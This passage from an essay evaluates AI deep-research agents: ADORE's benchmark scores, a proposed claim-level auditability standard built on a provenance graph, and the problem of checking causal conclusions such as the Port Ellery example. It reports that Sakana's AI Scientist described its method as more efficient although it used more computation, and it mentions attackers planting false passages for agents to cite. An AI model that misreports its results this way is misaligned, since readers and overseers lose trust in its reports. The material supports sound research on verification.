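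Limiting each section's evidence could encourage some faulty conclusions. If ADORE files the study of other cities only under "Other cities", the component writing the asthma section won't receive the best reason to doubt that the zone helped. A final section could combine the evidence, but only if ADORE makes the study available to that section too. ADORE also compresses long sources into summaries, which keep their citations but, as in other systems, may lose qualifications.

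### ADORE's results

ADORE ranked first on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard with a score of 52.65, but its leads over Tavily Research (52.44) and ThinkDepthAI (52.43) are too small to mean much. On DeepConsult, a set of business research questions, a model judge preferred ADORE's report to one from ChatGPT Deep Research in 77.2 percent of comparisons, preferred ChatGPT's in 4.4 percent and called 18.4 percent a tie. That is a large advantage, although Enterprise Deep Research won 71.6 percent of its comparisons against the same baseline.

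ADORE scored 64.11 on Atlassian's internal benchmark, where 50 represents the human-written reference. You et al. describe this as a 14.11 percent improvement over people, but the difference is 14.11 points on the scale. Their team also created the questions by working backward from existing company documents.

None of these tests directly measured unsupported claims. The DeepResearch Bench score is RACE, which rates comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well a report follows instructions. The benchmark's second measure, FACT, checks whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. According to Rao and colleagues, accuracy on FACT has ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The ADORE paper doesn't include a FACT score and leaves detailed measures of citation accuracy to future work.

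A good RACE score can't fill this gap, because AI-Q scored almost the same as ADORE in the tests by Hirsch and colleagues even though AI-Q's citation recall was much weaker. The ADORE paper also doesn't test the system without its Memory Bank. ADORE's results are therefore good evidence that its reports appeal to model judges, but they barely help determine whether restricting the writer made the reports more reliable.

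### What claim-level auditability would require

Neither system gives readers an agreed way to check how it reached a conclusion. In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard for this called claim-level auditability. Under this standard, an independent reviewer should be able to verify a report from its text, its sources and a graph connecting them, with far less effort than it took to produce the report. A system fails the standard if the reviewer has to repeat the research or reconstruct the agent's reasoning from logs.

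One example shows why logs aren't enough. Sakana's AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, tried to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time. It still reported improved training efficiency in its paper. The logs recorded what had run but not why the program treated higher accuracy as efficiency, and independent evaluators needed hours to trace the problem by hand.

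The proposed graph has three kinds of nodes. Source nodes store an excerpt with its address and date. Reasoning nodes store an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. Claim nodes store a statement and its location in the report. Each link records whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Supporting links also have a strength from 0 to 1.

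Four measures assess the result:

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source entails the claim / all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports / all conflicts between sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

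Provenance soundness is essentially citation precision with an explicit threshold for entailment. Contradiction transparency is more original but harder to calculate, because someone has to find the conflicts that the system missed, and fifty sources make 1,225 pairs to compare.

Rasheed and colleagues want these checks to run while the agent writes. A failed check would trigger another search, a revision or a request for human help, and the system would block any claim that remained unverified. Later systems have adopted parts of this idea. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) instructs its agent to map chapters to evidence and to record each conflict between sources with a dedicated tool. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) checks claims against experimental results and source papers, then repairs the report until a quality score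 passes a threshold or the system reaches a limit on attempts. (A threshold on an overall score is weaker than blocking individual claims, since a report could pass with one bad claim in it.)

As an illustration, the proposal compares two imagined answers to one question, each with four sources and three claims. Making the reasoning explicit raises soundness from 0.25 to 1 and contradiction transparency from 0 to 1 in this example. The proposal includes no test on a running system, so these values don't show how much a real agent would improve.

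### Objections to the proposal

Rasheed and colleagues answer several objections, including that better models will make a record of claims and evidence unnecessary. They reply that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. This is a strong argument, because readers can't tell before checking which of a good model's claims are its rare mistakes.

Another objection is that checking claims adds time and expense. Proponents argue that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim, and that any delay is small compared with the time people lose on a bad report. Checking whether a link exists should be that fast, but checking whether a long document entails a claim takes longer and costs more. By the earlier estimate, it is still far cheaper than having a person do it.

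The requirement that checking a report take far less effort than producing it also needs a clearer baseline. An agent might write a report in six minutes, and no person can verify 100 claims that quickly. The requirement makes more sense if the baseline is the effort a person would need to do the same research.

Audit effort could be a misleading measure if systems optimise for it. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it automatically by counting the steps and sources on a claim's path. By that count, a claim attached directly to two documents looks easier to check than the same claim with its reasoning written out, although a person would usually find the version with the reasoning easier to check.

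### Checking conclusions drawn from several claims

Because the soundness measure tests each source separately, it has the flaw described earlier and can't separate good synthesis from logical hallucination. Suppose the Port Ellery report contains these claims, each with a complete path through the graph:

| Claim | Sources cited | Citations that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The zone opened in March 2021. | Transport report, council notice | 2 of 2 |
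| Diesel traffic fell by 30 percent. | Transport report | 1 of 1 |
| Child asthma admissions fell by 18 percent. | Hospital bulletin | 1 of 1 |
| Diesel traffic fell by a larger percentage than admissions. | Transport report, hospital bulletin | 0 of 2 |
| The zone caused the fall in admissions. | Transport report, hospital bulletin | 0 of 2 |

Coverage is 100 percent and soundness is 50 percent. Deleting either the faulty causal claim or the sound comparison raises soundness to 67 percent.

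The reasoning nodes, as defined, don't solve this problem. A node might store the inference that the zone caused the fall. The claim then follows trivially from the node, but each link into the node still connects it to only one source. The graph would need a separate test of whether all the premises together entail the inference.

Contradiction transparency may not help either. A study showing that asthma also fell in cities without a zone weakens the inference drawn from the transport report and the hospital bulletin. But it contradicts neither source, so a search for conflicting facts could easily miss the problem.

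ClaimProbe has no separate measure for conclusions drawn from several claims. A strict judge would count the causal claim as a hallucination, but the reported fall in hallucination doesn't distinguish invented facts from faulty inferences. ADORE's evaluation checks for neither. Results from an earlier report-writing system hint at which errors may remain once invention becomes rare. Its citation recall and precision were both about 85 percent. Rao and colleagues note that most of its remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases and connections that the sources didn't support, and that few were invented sources.

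A record can do more to preserve a conclusion that someone has already established. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) tested "claim-locked" reporting, in which a program determines the direction of a clinical trial's result and stores it before a model writes the text. In a human audit of 120 reports per method, claim-locked reporting never reversed a result and left the direction unclear in four reports. The other methods had reversal rates of 5.6 to 14.3 percent. The difference is substantial, although zero reversals in 120 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The audit tested whether the writing preserved the stored direction, not whether that direction justified a broader conclusion, such as that doctors should use the treatment.

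*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing conclusions themselves. It requires a model judge to state what the relevant evidence establishes when taken together, what the claim adds beyond that, and whether any other evidence weakens the claim. The judge then scores the repair needed from 1 (none) to 5 (replace the claim). For Port Ellery, the judge should find that the evidence establishes two simultaneous falls, that the claim adds a cause, and that the figures from other cities weaken it. This test could reject the causal claim but accept the sound comparison.

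Such a test depends on the accuracy of its judge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 benchmark that tested whether judges could tell if cited evidence supported a claim. Even specially trained judges levelled off at about 80 percent on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Newer models probably do better, but joint conclusions are also harder to judge. The survey also warns that attackers can plant false passages for an agent to retrieve and cite. A claim record would preserve the link to a planted passage.

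A claim record could still make joint checks far less work. The earlier estimate for checking a report assumed that the judge knew which claims were conclusions. A record could mark them, since a conclusion links to other claims as well as to pages. The judge could first compare each conclusion with the few claims listed as its premises, then search the rest of the record for evidence against it. But this works only if the writer enters every conclusion. A writer drafting from a record that contains only the two Port Ellery figures can easily add a causal phrase, so the finished sentences need checking too.
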